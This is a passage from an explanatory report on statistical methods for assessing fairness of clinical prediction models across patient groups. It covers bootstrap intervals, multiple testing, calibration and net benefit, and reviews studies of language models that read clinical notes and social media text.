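Researchers often estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new set of the same size. They recompute the score, repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The method can show how uncertain a result from a small test set is. Feeney and colleagues used it on a model that grades aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from ultrasound scans. They measured balanced accuracy, here the mean recall across three grades of severity. For White patients, with at least 100 scans in each of three test sets, balanced accuracy was 73.6%, with an interval of 62.7% to 83.8%. For Black patients, with four or five scans per test set, it was 62.7%, with an interval of 0% to 100%.

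In very small samples, the bootstrap can also make a score look certain. If a model finds all six deaths in a group, every resample gives a recall of 100%, so the bootstrap interval is 100% to 100%. Wilson's formula gives 61% to 100%. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for predicting death in hospital among emergency patients, with a bootstrap interval of 1.000 to 1.000, from only 18 test records.

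The bootstrap is also unreliable for measures of how much groups differ. The measured recalls already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds a second round of it. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 groups with equal true scores. The 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value, even after the correction above. When the true scores differed, the intervals contained the true value in 10% to 15% of runs without the correction and 60% to 68% with it. Subtracting the noise from both rounds raised this coverage to between 93% and 99.7% across all their scenarios.

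The extra correction changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then measured how much recall varied by race and by age. White people made up 86% of the test data, and American Indian and Eskimo people 0.9%. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which suggested real differences, but the doubly corrected intervals included it.

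### Testing many gaps at once

A significance test at the 5% level wrongly finds a gap in about one in 20 comparisons where none exists. Checking 26 prediction tasks in four ethnic groups takes 104 comparisons, so about five would be significant by chance even if the model performed equally well in every group.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *k* with 5% × *k* / *m*, where *m* is the number of comparisons. It then counts as significant every result up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its limit. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the significant results at or below 5%, under certain assumptions about how the tests are related.

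Suppose ten comparisons give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and five values above 0.2. Five results are significant without correction, three after Benjamini-Hochberg correction and one after Bonferroni correction.

Either correction makes real gaps harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons, distinguishing 80% recall from 70% takes about 490 positives per group instead of 290. When groups are small, it is therefore better to choose a few important comparisons in advance.

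Roy and colleagues used a permutation test, which suits best-minus-worst gaps, together with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They shuffled the group labels among patients with the same outcome 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a gap at least as large as the real one. Small groups inflate the gap in the shuffled data too, so the comparison accounts for this upward bias.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

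Researchers can estimate a small group's score partly from related groups instead of dropping the group or merging it into "Other". Statisticians call this borrowing strength.

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity had fewer than ten patients.

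The simplest methods move each group's measured score towards the average, and move it most for small groups. In the four-group example, the share of a group's distance from the average that remains is V / (V + S), where V is the corrected variance (0.0030) and S is the group's squared standard error. For Asian patients that share is 7%, so their measured recall of 50% becomes 67.5%, close to the overall recall of 68.75%. The other estimates become 69.6% for White, 66.1% for Black and 71.1% for Hispanic patients, and the gap between the best and worst groups shrinks from 32 points to 5.

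These estimates are usually closer to the truth on average. But if the model really misses half the deaths among Asian patients, the method will hide that failure until there are more cases.

Newer methods use more information than the average. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (*Model-based metrics*, 2021) fit a second model of how risk scores are distributed among positives and negatives, given age, sex, ethnicity and other patient details. Estimates for Black men in their forties then draw on Black men of other ages and on men in their forties from other groups. They tested this on simulated patients and on real hospital readmissions among people with diabetes, comparing estimates from a small sample with those from the full dataset. The method's estimates of AUROC, precision and false alarm rate were generally more accurate than the plain ones, with the largest gains in the smallest groups.

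The method can also estimate AUROC less accurately than the plain one. This happened in simulations where scores depended on combinations of traits, such as race and age together, but the second model ignored those combinations. A check on held-out patients revealed the poor fit. If the fit is poor, Miller and colleagues advise improving the second model or returning to the plain estimate. They also warn that borrowing makes the groups' estimates depend on one another, so the gap between them is harder to measure.

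Herlihy and colleagues instead predict each group's score from its gender, age and ethnicity and from averages such as its number of previous hospital visits. A group's estimate can depart from the general pattern if the data support it. In tests on samples of 5,000 diabetes admissions, their method was much more accurate than the plain method for groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true score about as often as they should. The intervals from Miller and colleagues' method were narrower still but contained the true score too rarely. Simply pulling scores towards the average was about as accurate as the new method, but Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate intervals for it.

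### "No significant gap" is not equality

Even after pooling information across groups, Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference in the share of readmitted patients the model missed in each group. They say the samples were too small to settle the question and that their result is not evidence of equal performance. The groups did differ in false alarm rates, which are calculated from the patients who were not readmitted.

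Roy and colleagues report the smallest detectable gap for every comparison. Using synthetic patients, they defined the gap between groups as the larger of the differences in recall and false alarm rate. Across age groups, this gap averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 positives, and the smallest detectable gap was 33 points. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest group had about three positives and the smallest detectable gap was 102 points, which is larger than any possible gap.

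The formula is only a rough guide because it treats both groups as if they were as small as the smallest group. It gave a smallest detectable gap of 60 points, yet the race gap of 27 points was significant in 11 of the 16 diseases. This is probably partly because the measure includes false alarms, whose rate can be estimated from many more patients than recall can.

Shafiq and colleagues faced the same problem with real patients. Their model had an AUROC of 0.822 for Hispanic patients (interval 0.774 to 0.923), the lowest of any ethnic group, compared with 0.892 for White patients and 0.929 for Black patients. The Hispanic result used 18,786 records from only 511 people, and several records from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. The team therefore resampled patients instead of records, which gives a more realistic interval. They conclude that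 they can't tell from the data whether the difference is real, and they call for more evaluation before anyone uses the model.

They also note that the intervals for all the ethnic groups overlap, and that overlap is not a test of equality. Intervals can overlap even when the difference between groups is statistically significant. If a model finds 80% of 250 positives in one group and 70% of 250 in another, the intervals overlap, at roughly 75% to 85% and 64% to 76%, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.01.

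Showing that a model serves two groups about equally well requires a different test. A researcher first decides how large a gap would be tolerable, perhaps 10 points, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. If recall is truly 70% in both groups, a study needs about 440 positives in each group to have an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point limit, and about 1,770 with a 5-point limit.

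## Measures that use the risk score: ranking, calibration and clinical benefit by group

Recall, precision and F1 depend only on which patients a model flags. At a threshold of 15%, a missed patient with a score of 14% counts the same as one with a score of 1%. Suppose groups A and B have the same recall, but most missed cases score 14% in group A and 1% in group B. Lowering the threshold slightly would then raise recall mainly in group A. Measures that use the risk score can detect such differences. They assess how well the model ranks patients, whether its predicted risks match what happens, and how much patients benefit from its flags.

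### Ranking within and between groups

AUROC for a single group uses only pairs of patients from that group:

AUROC(m) = P(a positive scores higher than a negative | both belong to group m)

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk predicted by ADNEX, an ovarian cancer model, by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. If a model made this error in only one group, AUROC within that group would not change, but the group's recall at a shared threshold would fall to almost zero.

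The xAUC, described earlier, detects the problem by comparing positives from one group with negatives from another. It produces a value for every ordered pair of groups, so five groups have 25 values, counting the within-group ones. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose a single value per group, the group-level AUROC or gAUC:

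gAUC(m) = P(a positive scores higher than a negative | at least one of them belongs to group m)

In the earlier example, AUROC was 1 within each group, but every positive in group B ranked below every negative in group A. Suppose group A now has 100 positives and 900 negatives, and group B has 10 positives and 90 negatives. The table shows the pairs that count towards group B's gAUC.

| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
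|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | Group B | 900 | 900 |
| Group A | Group B | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Group B | Group A | 9,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 18,900 | 9,900 |

Group B's gAUC is 9,900 / 18,900, or 0.52. Group A's is 0.92, because most of its pairs lie within the group.

The gAUC doesn't show whether a group's scores are too low or too high. If the model instead scored group B so high that its negatives ranked above group A's positives, group B's gAUC would again be 0.52. A shared threshold would tend to miss positives in group B in the original example, but cause extra false alarms there in this one. The xAUC distinguishes the two cases, so its values are worth checking when the gAUC is low.

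Wang and colleagues tested the metric on PREVENT, the heart risk equations, using the health records of 166,088 US patients, of whom 2,934 developed heart disease or stroke caused by narrowed arteries. They calculated gAUC for whether a patient had such an event, and a version of the concordance index, which measures how often, of two patients, the one who has an event sooner has the higher score.

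| | AUROC within group | gAUC | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Hispanic | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

The within-group scores are nearly equal across ethnic groups, while the group-level scores differ by up to 8 points. This supports the claim that within-group AUROC can miss differences in ranking between groups. But the two group-level scores order the groups differently. Asian and Hispanic patients have the lowest gAUC among the ethnic groups but the highest group-level concordance, and the order also reverses for patients with public insurance. The paper's main text doesn't explain the reversal, so neither score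 reliably shows which group PREVENT ranks worse. Wang and colleagues say that the statistical properties of both measures need more study and that estimates for small groups are highly uncertain.

A lower rank isn't necessarily an error either. If the positives in one group are mostly young people with few risk factors, an accurate model would give them lower scores than many older people who stay healthy. Calibration measures whether the scores are too low.

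### Calibration in each group

The simplest check compares the number of events in a group with the number the model predicted, which is the sum of its patients' risk scores:

O:E ratio = observed events / sum of predicted risks

A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates the group's risk. If it predicts 50 deaths in a group and 75 patients die, the ratio is 1.5. The harm to patients depends on the treatment threshold. Matos and colleagues note that guidelines for preventing heart disease recommend action at fixed risks, such as 7.5%. If a group's true risks are 1.5 times the predicted ones, a patient with a predicted risk of 6% has a true risk of 9% and misses treatment.

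A model can have a ratio of 1 and still make serious errors that cancel out. In this invented example, the model gives the same scores to 1,000 patients in each group.

| Predicted risk | Patients per group | Expected events | Observed, group A | Observed, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 40 (5%) | 72 (9%) |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 60 (30%) | 28 (14%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

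The O:E ratio is 1 in both groups. But at a threshold of 10%, the model flags the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 30% and finds 60% of the positives in group A and 28% in group B.

A calibration curve plots observed risk against predicted risk. Group A's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Group B's curve is much flatter, because the model's high predictions are too high and its low ones too low. Researchers should draw a separate curve for each group, since a single curve for all patients would follow the largest group.

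Some researchers reduce the curve to a single number, the expected calibration error. They divide patients into bins by predicted risk and average the distance between predicted and observed risk. For group B, the error is 6.4 points with the two bins above but zero with all patients in one bin. The error also doesn't distinguish underestimation, which leads to missed cases, from overestimation, which leads to false alarms. For these reasons, Matos and colleagues advise using such numbers only with a calibration plot for each group and a measure of ranking.

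Small groups limit this check as much as they limit recall. With 25 observed events, the 95% interval for the O:E ratio runs from about 35% below the measured value to 48% above it. Estimating a whole calibration curve takes many more events than estimating a single ratio, because each part of the curve is estimated from only some of them.

### Net benefit

Calibration and ranking don't show whether using the model does patients any good. Net benefit does this by subtracting the harm of false alarms from the gain of finding true cases:

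Net benefit = recall × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t / (1 − t)

The last term, the threshold odds, weights each false alarm according to the decision threshold *t*. The table uses the example from the F1 section, with equal error rates in both groups, and a threshold of 10%, where the odds are 1/9.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 5% |
| True positives per 1,000 | 160 | 40 |
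| False alarms per 1,000 | 80 | 95 |
| Net benefit of the model | 0.151 | 0.029 |
| Net benefit of flagging everyone | 0.111 | −0.056 |
| Net benefit of flagging nobody | 0 | 0 |

In group 1, using the model is worth as much as finding 151 positives per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Group 2's figure is much lower because it has fewer positives to find, so the difference doesn't mean that the model works badly there. A fairer comparison is how much the model improves on the best simple policy in each group. In group 1, that policy is to flag everyone, and the model adds the equivalent of 40 positives per 1,000 patients. In group 2, it is to flag nobody, and the model adds 29.

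Ordinary net benefit has a flaw when researchers compare groups. It is zero in every group if a hospital treats nobody, but that policy leaves 200 people per 1,000 untreated in group 1 and 50 in group 2. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct this by adding the share of people who don't have the condition:

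Subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of the condition's harm that treatment prevents in a true positive. A value of 1 means treatment makes the patient as well off as someone without the condition, and 0 means it prevents none of the harm. A group's score is 1 if the condition doesn't burden the group, and 0 if everyone in it has the condition and nobody gets treatment. With λ = 0.5, the scores without a model are 0.800 in group 1 and 0.950 in group 2. With the model they are 0.876 and 0.965, so the gap shrinks from 0.150 to 0.089.

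### Diabetes and lung screening

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure on a model that predicts whether a person will develop type 2 diabetes within five years. Doctors could use the model to refer people to a diet and exercise programme. The data came from 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British research database, of whom 94.3% were White, 2.1% Asian and 1.6% Black. The threshold was 15%, and λ was 0.58 because one such programme had reduced new cases of diabetes by 58%. The scores below are per 10,000 people.

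| | White | Other | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 9,801 | 9,679 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
| Use the model, with ethnicity as an input | 9,808 | 9,690 | 9,597 | 9,435 |
| Gain | 7 | 11 | 25 | 55 |

Asian people gained most because they had the highest rate of diabetes, about 6.2% over five years compared with 2.0% for White people. The model reduced the gap between the two groups by 48 points (95% interval 32 to 66), from 421 to 373. Most of the gap remains because the groups develop diabetes at different rates, so the change in the gap is more informative about the model than the gap's size.

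A version without ethnicity as an input underestimated risk in the Asian, Black and "Other" groups. Its net benefit for Asian people was 32 points lower than that of the version with ethnicity (interval 16 to 49), a loss of more than half of their gain. The calibration results had already shown the underestimation, and subgroup net benefit showed how much benefit would be lost. Even the version with ethnicity made predictions that were too extreme in the three smaller groups, like those for group B in the calibration example.

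The team also tested referring a random 5% of people. This narrowed the gap too, but only because needless referrals left both White and Asian people worse off. As with recall, a smaller gap alone is not enough to recommend a policy.

The other case was a model used to select people for lung cancer scans, tested on 480,488 people with a threshold of 1.5% and λ of 0.20. The population was divided into fifths by deprivation, not by ethnicity. Screening with the model raised the score of the most deprived fifth by 5.0 points per 10,000 (interval 4.2 to 5.8) and narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest fifths from 42 points to 38.

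When there are enough scans for everyone above the threshold, helping one group takes nothing from another. The team then assumed that only 3% of people could have a scan, so offering more scans to the most deprived fifth would leave fewer for others. Changing how the scans were shared moved the score of the most deprived fifth by up to 4.2 points but the score of the whole population by only 0.8. A screening programme could therefore favour the most deprived people with little loss in the population's score.

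These results depend on the chosen threshold and λ, and both could differ between groups. If a diabetes programme worked less well for Asian people, for example, their gain would be smaller than the one in the table. The formula allows separate values for each group, but researchers would need good evidence on treatment in each.

### What the 2026 review recommends

Matos and colleagues screened 820 records from 2014 to 2024 and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers, nearly half of them from AI research. Of these metrics, 33 depend on a threshold. Only 19 were designed for health care, and subgroup net benefit was the only one that measured clinical benefit.

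The review suggests first checking whether the labels may carry past inequities, as health-care costs did in the US model described earlier. If they may, a measure that ignores the labels, such as the parity gap, is more appropriate. If the labels are sound, the remaining choices are whether to assess scores or flags, and whether to measure ranking, calibration, error rates or clinical benefit. The review then rates each metric as recommended under stated conditions, to be used with caution, or inadvisable.

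| Compared between groups | Rating | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Recommended | With a calibration measure |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | If there is a clear clinical rationale |
| Recall | Caution | Only together with false positive rates |
| Worst-group recall | Caution | One small group can determine it, and it may encourage lowering performance elsewhere |
| Equalized odds as a single score | Inadvisable | Unclear how to combine two error rates |
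| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | Inadvisable | Favours groups with higher prevalence |
| F1 | Inadvisable | Improper, as explained earlier |
| xAUC | Inadvisable for now | Too little testing |

The objection to equalized odds is that it merges the gaps in two error rates into one average, so its rating doesn't contradict the one for recall, even though both concern the same rates. An average difference of 5 points could mean a recall gap of 10 points and no gap in false alarms, or a gap of 5 points in each.

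AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to prevalence, or about 0.20 in a group with 20% prevalence and 0.05 in one with 5%.

Only one metric besides AUROC and subgroup net benefit received the top rating. It compares the share of patients flagged in each group after accounting for legitimate differences such as other illnesses.

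The ratings are expert judgements, and the team did not test the metrics in simulations. They are also somewhat inconsistent, because the review marks xAUC down for a lack of testing but recommends subgroup net benefit, which it says also needs more testing. Van Calster co-wrote both this review and the earlier guidance that rejected F1, so the two are not independent. However, readers can check the arithmetic behind the case against F1 without relying on the authority of either publication.

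### Why many teams still report recall gaps

Matos and colleagues say threshold-based metrics are popular partly because they are easy to compute and interpret. A recall gap can be calculated from flags and labels alone, which helps when a vendor's software shows staff alerts but not risk scores. Doctors and patients can also understand "the model missed 40% of cases in this group" without learning what a calibration slope is.

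Recall is also worth reporting because, once a hospital has fixed its threshold, the model affects patients through its flags, and recall measures the share of patients with the outcome who are flagged. It doesn't require an estimate of λ, which may be unknown for the group in question. A study that reports recall, specificity and prevalence for each group at the hospital's threshold lets readers calculate net benefit. Readers can't recover ranking or calibration from flags, so the best report would also include a calibration curve for each group.

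### Reporting guidelines and legal duties

The TRIPOD+AI guideline, published in 2024, sets out what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model. Eleven of its 27 items concern underserved groups, according to Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues. Following the guideline, they advise researchers to concentrate on groups with known health inequalities. Matos and colleagues say that such guidelines, including TRIPOD+AI, treat fairness cautiously and in little detail. They did not count how many studies comply, but they found that researchers rarely give confidence intervals for fairness metrics and often examine only one attribute at a time, which suggests that thorough reporting by group is uncommon.

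In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Under § 92.210 of its implementing rule (eCFR), hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use any of these traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule doesn't specify a metric, and hospitals don't have to identify a model that lacks such inputs, even if it misses more cases in one group. A court struck down parts of the rule on gender identity in October 2025, but the rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). In July 2026, HHS, the US health department, stopped treating unintended racial disparities as violations of Title VI, the civil rights law from which the Section 1557 rule takes its specific bans on race discrimination. Statistical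 disparities can still serve as evidence of intent, but a recall gap between ethnic groups is probably weaker legal evidence than before. HHS also plans to propose changes to the Section 1557 rule, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights.

A 2023 rule separately required developers of certified health-record software to publish 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its fairness testing (The Regulatory Review, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, 2026). The government later proposed dropping this "model card" requirement (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). In October 2026, HHS finalised a scaled-back version of the proposal that kept most of its core aims (Landi, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, 2026). A hospital buying a model should therefore ask for results by group in the contract instead of relying on the certification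 rules.

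## Gaps found in models that read clinical text

Researchers first found many gaps by gender and ethnicity in models that read clinical notes. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on the notes in MIMIC-III and tested it on 57 prediction tasks, comparing its performance across patients grouped by gender, ethnicity, language and insurance. The random-seed experiments described earlier reused about half of these tasks.

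### Fifty-seven predictions from one hospital's notes

The team started from SciBERT, a version of the language model BERT that other researchers had trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on the hospital's notes. BERT models convert a passage of text into a list of numbers. The team then kept the language model fixed, added each patient's age and three severity scores to these numbers, and trained a small neural network for each task. One task was to predict death in hospital from the notes of the first 48 hours. The other 56 tasks were to predict 28 labels, each once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note alone. The labels covered 25 conditions, such as shock and pneumonia, and three broad categories, such as "any chronic disease". They came from billing codes, which contain errors.

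For each task, the team chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation patients, then drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test set to get a 95% interval for each gap. The table gives the number of tasks with a significant gap and, in brackets, how many of those gaps favoured the group. In the last column, a gap favours the group if the model flagged its patients more often.

| Group | Recall | Specificity | Share flagged |
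|---|---|---|---|
| Men (compared with women) | 13 (8) | 20 (16) | 25 (9) |
| White | 4 (3) | 12 (2) | 22 (18) |
| Black | 5 (1) | 11 (2) | 18 (13) |
| Hispanic | 7 (0) | 20 (20) | 18 (0) |
| Asian | 8 (5) | 8 (4) | 7 (7) |
| "Other" ethnicity | 10 (0) | 9 (9) | 8 (0) |
| Medicare | 33 (28) | 48 (3) | 51 (47) |

Hispanic patients had the clearest pattern. Wherever there was a significant difference, the model flagged them less often, missed more of their cases and raised fewer false alarms among them. A model that gives a group lower scores overall would produce these results. Lower scores can be correct if the group is less ill, and the study did not check calibration, so the counts don't show whether the model underestimated Hispanic patients' risk. Medicare patients, who are mostly older, had the opposite pattern, with higher recall and more false alarms.

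The gender result is weaker. If each gap were equally likely to favour either sex, eight or more of the 13 would favour men about 29% of the time. Differences in prevalence could also cause some of these gaps. Coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, was recorded for 38% of men and 26% of women. (The paper's table has these columns swapped, since only this order gives the overall rate of 32.7%.) A model with accurate risks would give women lower scores for this condition on average, so a single threshold would tend to find a smaller share of their cases.

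With 57 tasks, about three gaps would be significant by chance. The number expected by chance is higher for ethnic groups, because the team compared each group with whichever other group differed from it most. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the number of significant gaps fell from 13 to 6 for gender, from 5 to 2 for Black patients and from 4 to 0 for White patients. It stayed at 7 for Hispanic patients and 10 for the "Other" group, and all of those gaps were unfavourable.

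The corrected table puts the share of the six gender gaps that favour men at 30%, which is impossible with six tasks. The Medicare count also rises from 33 to 35, although a correction of this kind can only remove significant results. Either the two analyses differed in some other way or one contains an error. The gender counts are therefore best treated as rough.

The number of significant gaps also depends on group size. More than half of the patients were on Medicare, so even small gaps for them could reach significance. The Hispanic group was far smaller, so its seven gaps were probably large, but the count doesn't show how large.

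Zhang and colleagues suggest that women's illnesses may be harder to identify because women more often have several conditions at once, and that Black and Hispanic patients may use health care less. They did not test either explanation. They also note that they did not examine combinations of gender and ethnicity, such as Black women, and could not separate the effects of too little data, poor data and bias in care.

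### Trying to remove gender from the model

The team then used adversarial debiasing to try to remove gender information from the language model. During training, a second network predicts the patient's gender from the numbers the language model produces. The language model learns to make those predictions fail while still learning to process text. If this works, the numbers should contain little information about gender.

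After debiasing, the number of tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women fell only from 13 to 9, with five of the nine favouring men. The number with a specificity gap stayed at 20, and the number with a parity gap at 25. The model's numerical representations of the text still contained a lot of information about gender, as a new classifier trained to predict gender from them had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 before debiasing. Overall performance barely changed, with the AUROC for predicting death in hospital going from 0.867 to 0.860.

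Removing ethnicity in the same way worked no better. Hispanic patients went from seven significant recall gaps to six, none in their favour, and patients in the "Other" category went from ten to eleven.

Zhang and colleagues think the second network may have been too weak for a language model of this size, and that a much larger second network would be impractical to train. They also question the goal of removing all information about gender from the predictions, because the model would then flag equal shares of men and women, which is the wrong target when prevalence differs. They say the method could in theory serve other definitions of fairness if it were applied while training for a specific task, but they leave that to future work.

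### Removing names from records

Removing names and other identifying details from clinical notes is a task that allows a cleaner comparison between groups. Hospitals have to do this before they share notes for research, and software does much of the work. Recall here is the share of name mentions that the software finds. A missed name can expose a patient to identity theft, so groups with lower recall have less privacy.

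For *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), Xiao, Lim and colleagues built 16 sets of names that differed by gender, race, popularity and decade of popularity. They inserted the names into 100 templates based on real discharge records, which gave 16,000 notes with 116,160 name mentions. Every set used the same templates, so differences in illness or writing style between groups could not affect the result. They compared races using names of similar popularity.

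The table gives results for nine tools and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The last two columns show how far the groups' recalls were from overall recall, on average, in percentage points.

| Tool | Recall | Distance by race | Distance by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 62.9% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Stanza | 88.1% | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| flair | 97.4% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | 92.5% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Microsoft | 96.0% | 2.3 | 0.3 |
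| Google | 86.9% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| NeuroNER | 94.4% | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Philter | 79.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MIST | 75.1% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 98.0% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

All nine tools found women's names at least as often as men's. Differences by race were larger. The Amazon, Microsoft and Google tools did better on White and Hispanic names than on Black and Asian ones. NeuroNER had the largest difference by race, although its overall recall was among the best. Its recall for Asian names was about 9 percentage points below its overall recall, or about 12 points below the average for the other three groups.

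Recall can be equal across groups and still be poor. Philter, which relies on fixed rules, has equal recall for every race, but it misses a fifth of all names, and only 23% of the words it marks are names.

Names with another meaning in English, such as "An" or "Cleveland", were the hardest for the tools. This does not explain the gap between racial groups, because the order of the groups stayed about the same for most tools when Xiao and colleagues tested only names of this kind.

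Further training NeuroNER on clinical text containing a diverse set of names raised its recall on names it had not seen from 95.3% to 97.8% and reduced the average distance by race from 4.4 to 1.9 points. Training on the same text with only the most popular names lowered recall to 86.5% and raised the distance to 6.5 points. All of the most popular US names are mainly associated with White people, so a developer who picks common names at random can easily make the tool worse for people of other races.

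GPT-4 nearly eliminated the racial difference without further training, although small differences by gender remained. Even at 98% recall, it would miss about one name mention in every seven notes of this kind. The test groups patients by name, so recall for a real Asian patient called Smith would be the recall measured for the name Smith.

### Detecting depression from tweets

Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, studied text that patients write themselves. They used two overlapping sets of Twitter users, one of 950 and one of 2,800, half of whom had publicly reported a depression diagnosis. The classifier was a logistic regression on word use and topics. The datasets omit identifying details for privacy, so the team estimated gender and race from the tweets and kept only users for whom the estimate was more than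 95% certain. They had to merge Black, Hispanic and Asian users into one group, "people of colour", because there were so few of them.

In the smaller dataset, F1 was 0.77 for White women and 0.41 for women of colour. In the larger one, it was highest for women of colour, at 0.91, and lowest for men of colour, at 0.45. A classifier that flagged everyone would score 0.67 in a group where half the people had depression, so both low scores are very poor.

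The reversal makes it hard to say which group such classifiers perform worse for. The paper's margins of error are narrow, at ±0.013 for the score of 0.41, but they come from averaging 100 retrained classifiers and probably leave out most of the uncertainty from testing on few people. The datasets matched users with and without depression by age and gender but not by race, so the prevalence of depression may differ between the racial groups, which would make their F1 scores differ even if error rates were equal.

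The team also changed the make-up of the training data in the larger dataset, first to match US depression rates by group and then to include equal numbers from each group.

| F1 | Original data | Matched to US rates | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

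Using equal numbers of users from each group narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from 0.46 to 0.34, but almost entirely by lowering the higher scores. Matching the data to US rates raised the score for men of colour by 0.11 but lowered the other three groups' scores by 0.04 to 0.09. Much of the loss came from discarding users to balance the data.

Part of the gap may arise because the language linked to depression differs between groups. Earlier research found that people with depression use more first-person pronouns, but Aguirre and colleagues did not find this pattern among people of colour in the smaller dataset or among men of colour in the larger one. A classifier that learns the pattern mostly from White users would work less well for these groups, however many tweets it processes. But the labels depend on who discloses a diagnosis online, which may also vary between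 cultures.

### Predicting diabetes before the diagnosis

More recent studies test large language models. Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, predicted type 2 diabetes from notes written before the diagnosis. They tested on 712 patients from a private US hospital and 291 from the Boston data. They matched patients who did and did not develop diabetes by age, gender and race, so prevalence was roughly 50% in each group.

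The team compared four models. HiTGNN puts the events in a patient's notes in chronological order and passes them to a neural network. CLSTM is a simpler network that reads the medical terms in each note. In REVEAL, a language model with 8 billion parameters writes ten predictions with reasons, and a smaller model picks the most credible. The fourth is a small Llama language model trained to answer "true" or "false". The table gives each group's recall minus the recall of everyone else, in percentage points.

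| | HiTGNN | CLSTM | REVEAL | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private hospital: overall recall** | 58% | 77% | 61% | 79% |
| Women | 0 | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| Black | +8 | +8 | +8 | +6 |
| Hispanic | −8 | −9 | 0 | +1 |
| **Boston: overall recall** | 52% | 48% | 36% | 47% |
| Women | +12 | +20 | −10 | +19 |
| Black | +5 | +18 | −6 | +16 |
| Hispanic | −3 | −6 | +15 | −5 |
| Asian | −37 | −33 | −3 | −32 |

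Most of these gaps could be due to chance. The Boston test set has 147 positives, so even if they were split evenly between men and women, the margin of error for a gap would be about ±16 points. At the private hospital, which has 356 positives, it would be about ±10.

The figures for Asian patients in Boston are harder to dismiss. Three models have gaps of more than 30 points, and HiTGNN's AUROC for Asian patients is 0.50, no better than chance, so lowering the threshold would not help. But Asian patients are the smallest group, and all the models read the same patients' notes, so the agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks. REVEAL's gap is only −3, but that doesn't show it works well, since its overall recall was just 36%.

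Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested adding the patient's demographics to the language models' prompt. Overall performance improved, but gender and race gaps grew at the private hospital. In Boston, gender gaps shrank, while race gaps shifted in favour of Asian patients.

The team tested the 8-billion-parameter model's assumptions about each group by giving it only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender. It sometimes predicted higher risks for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than for White patients, which fits US diabetes rates. But some of its explanations cited higher rates in White people, while others cited higher rates in Black and Hispanic people. The team concludes that some of the improvement may come from unstable assumptions about groups rather than evidence about the patient.

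### Triage in the emergency department

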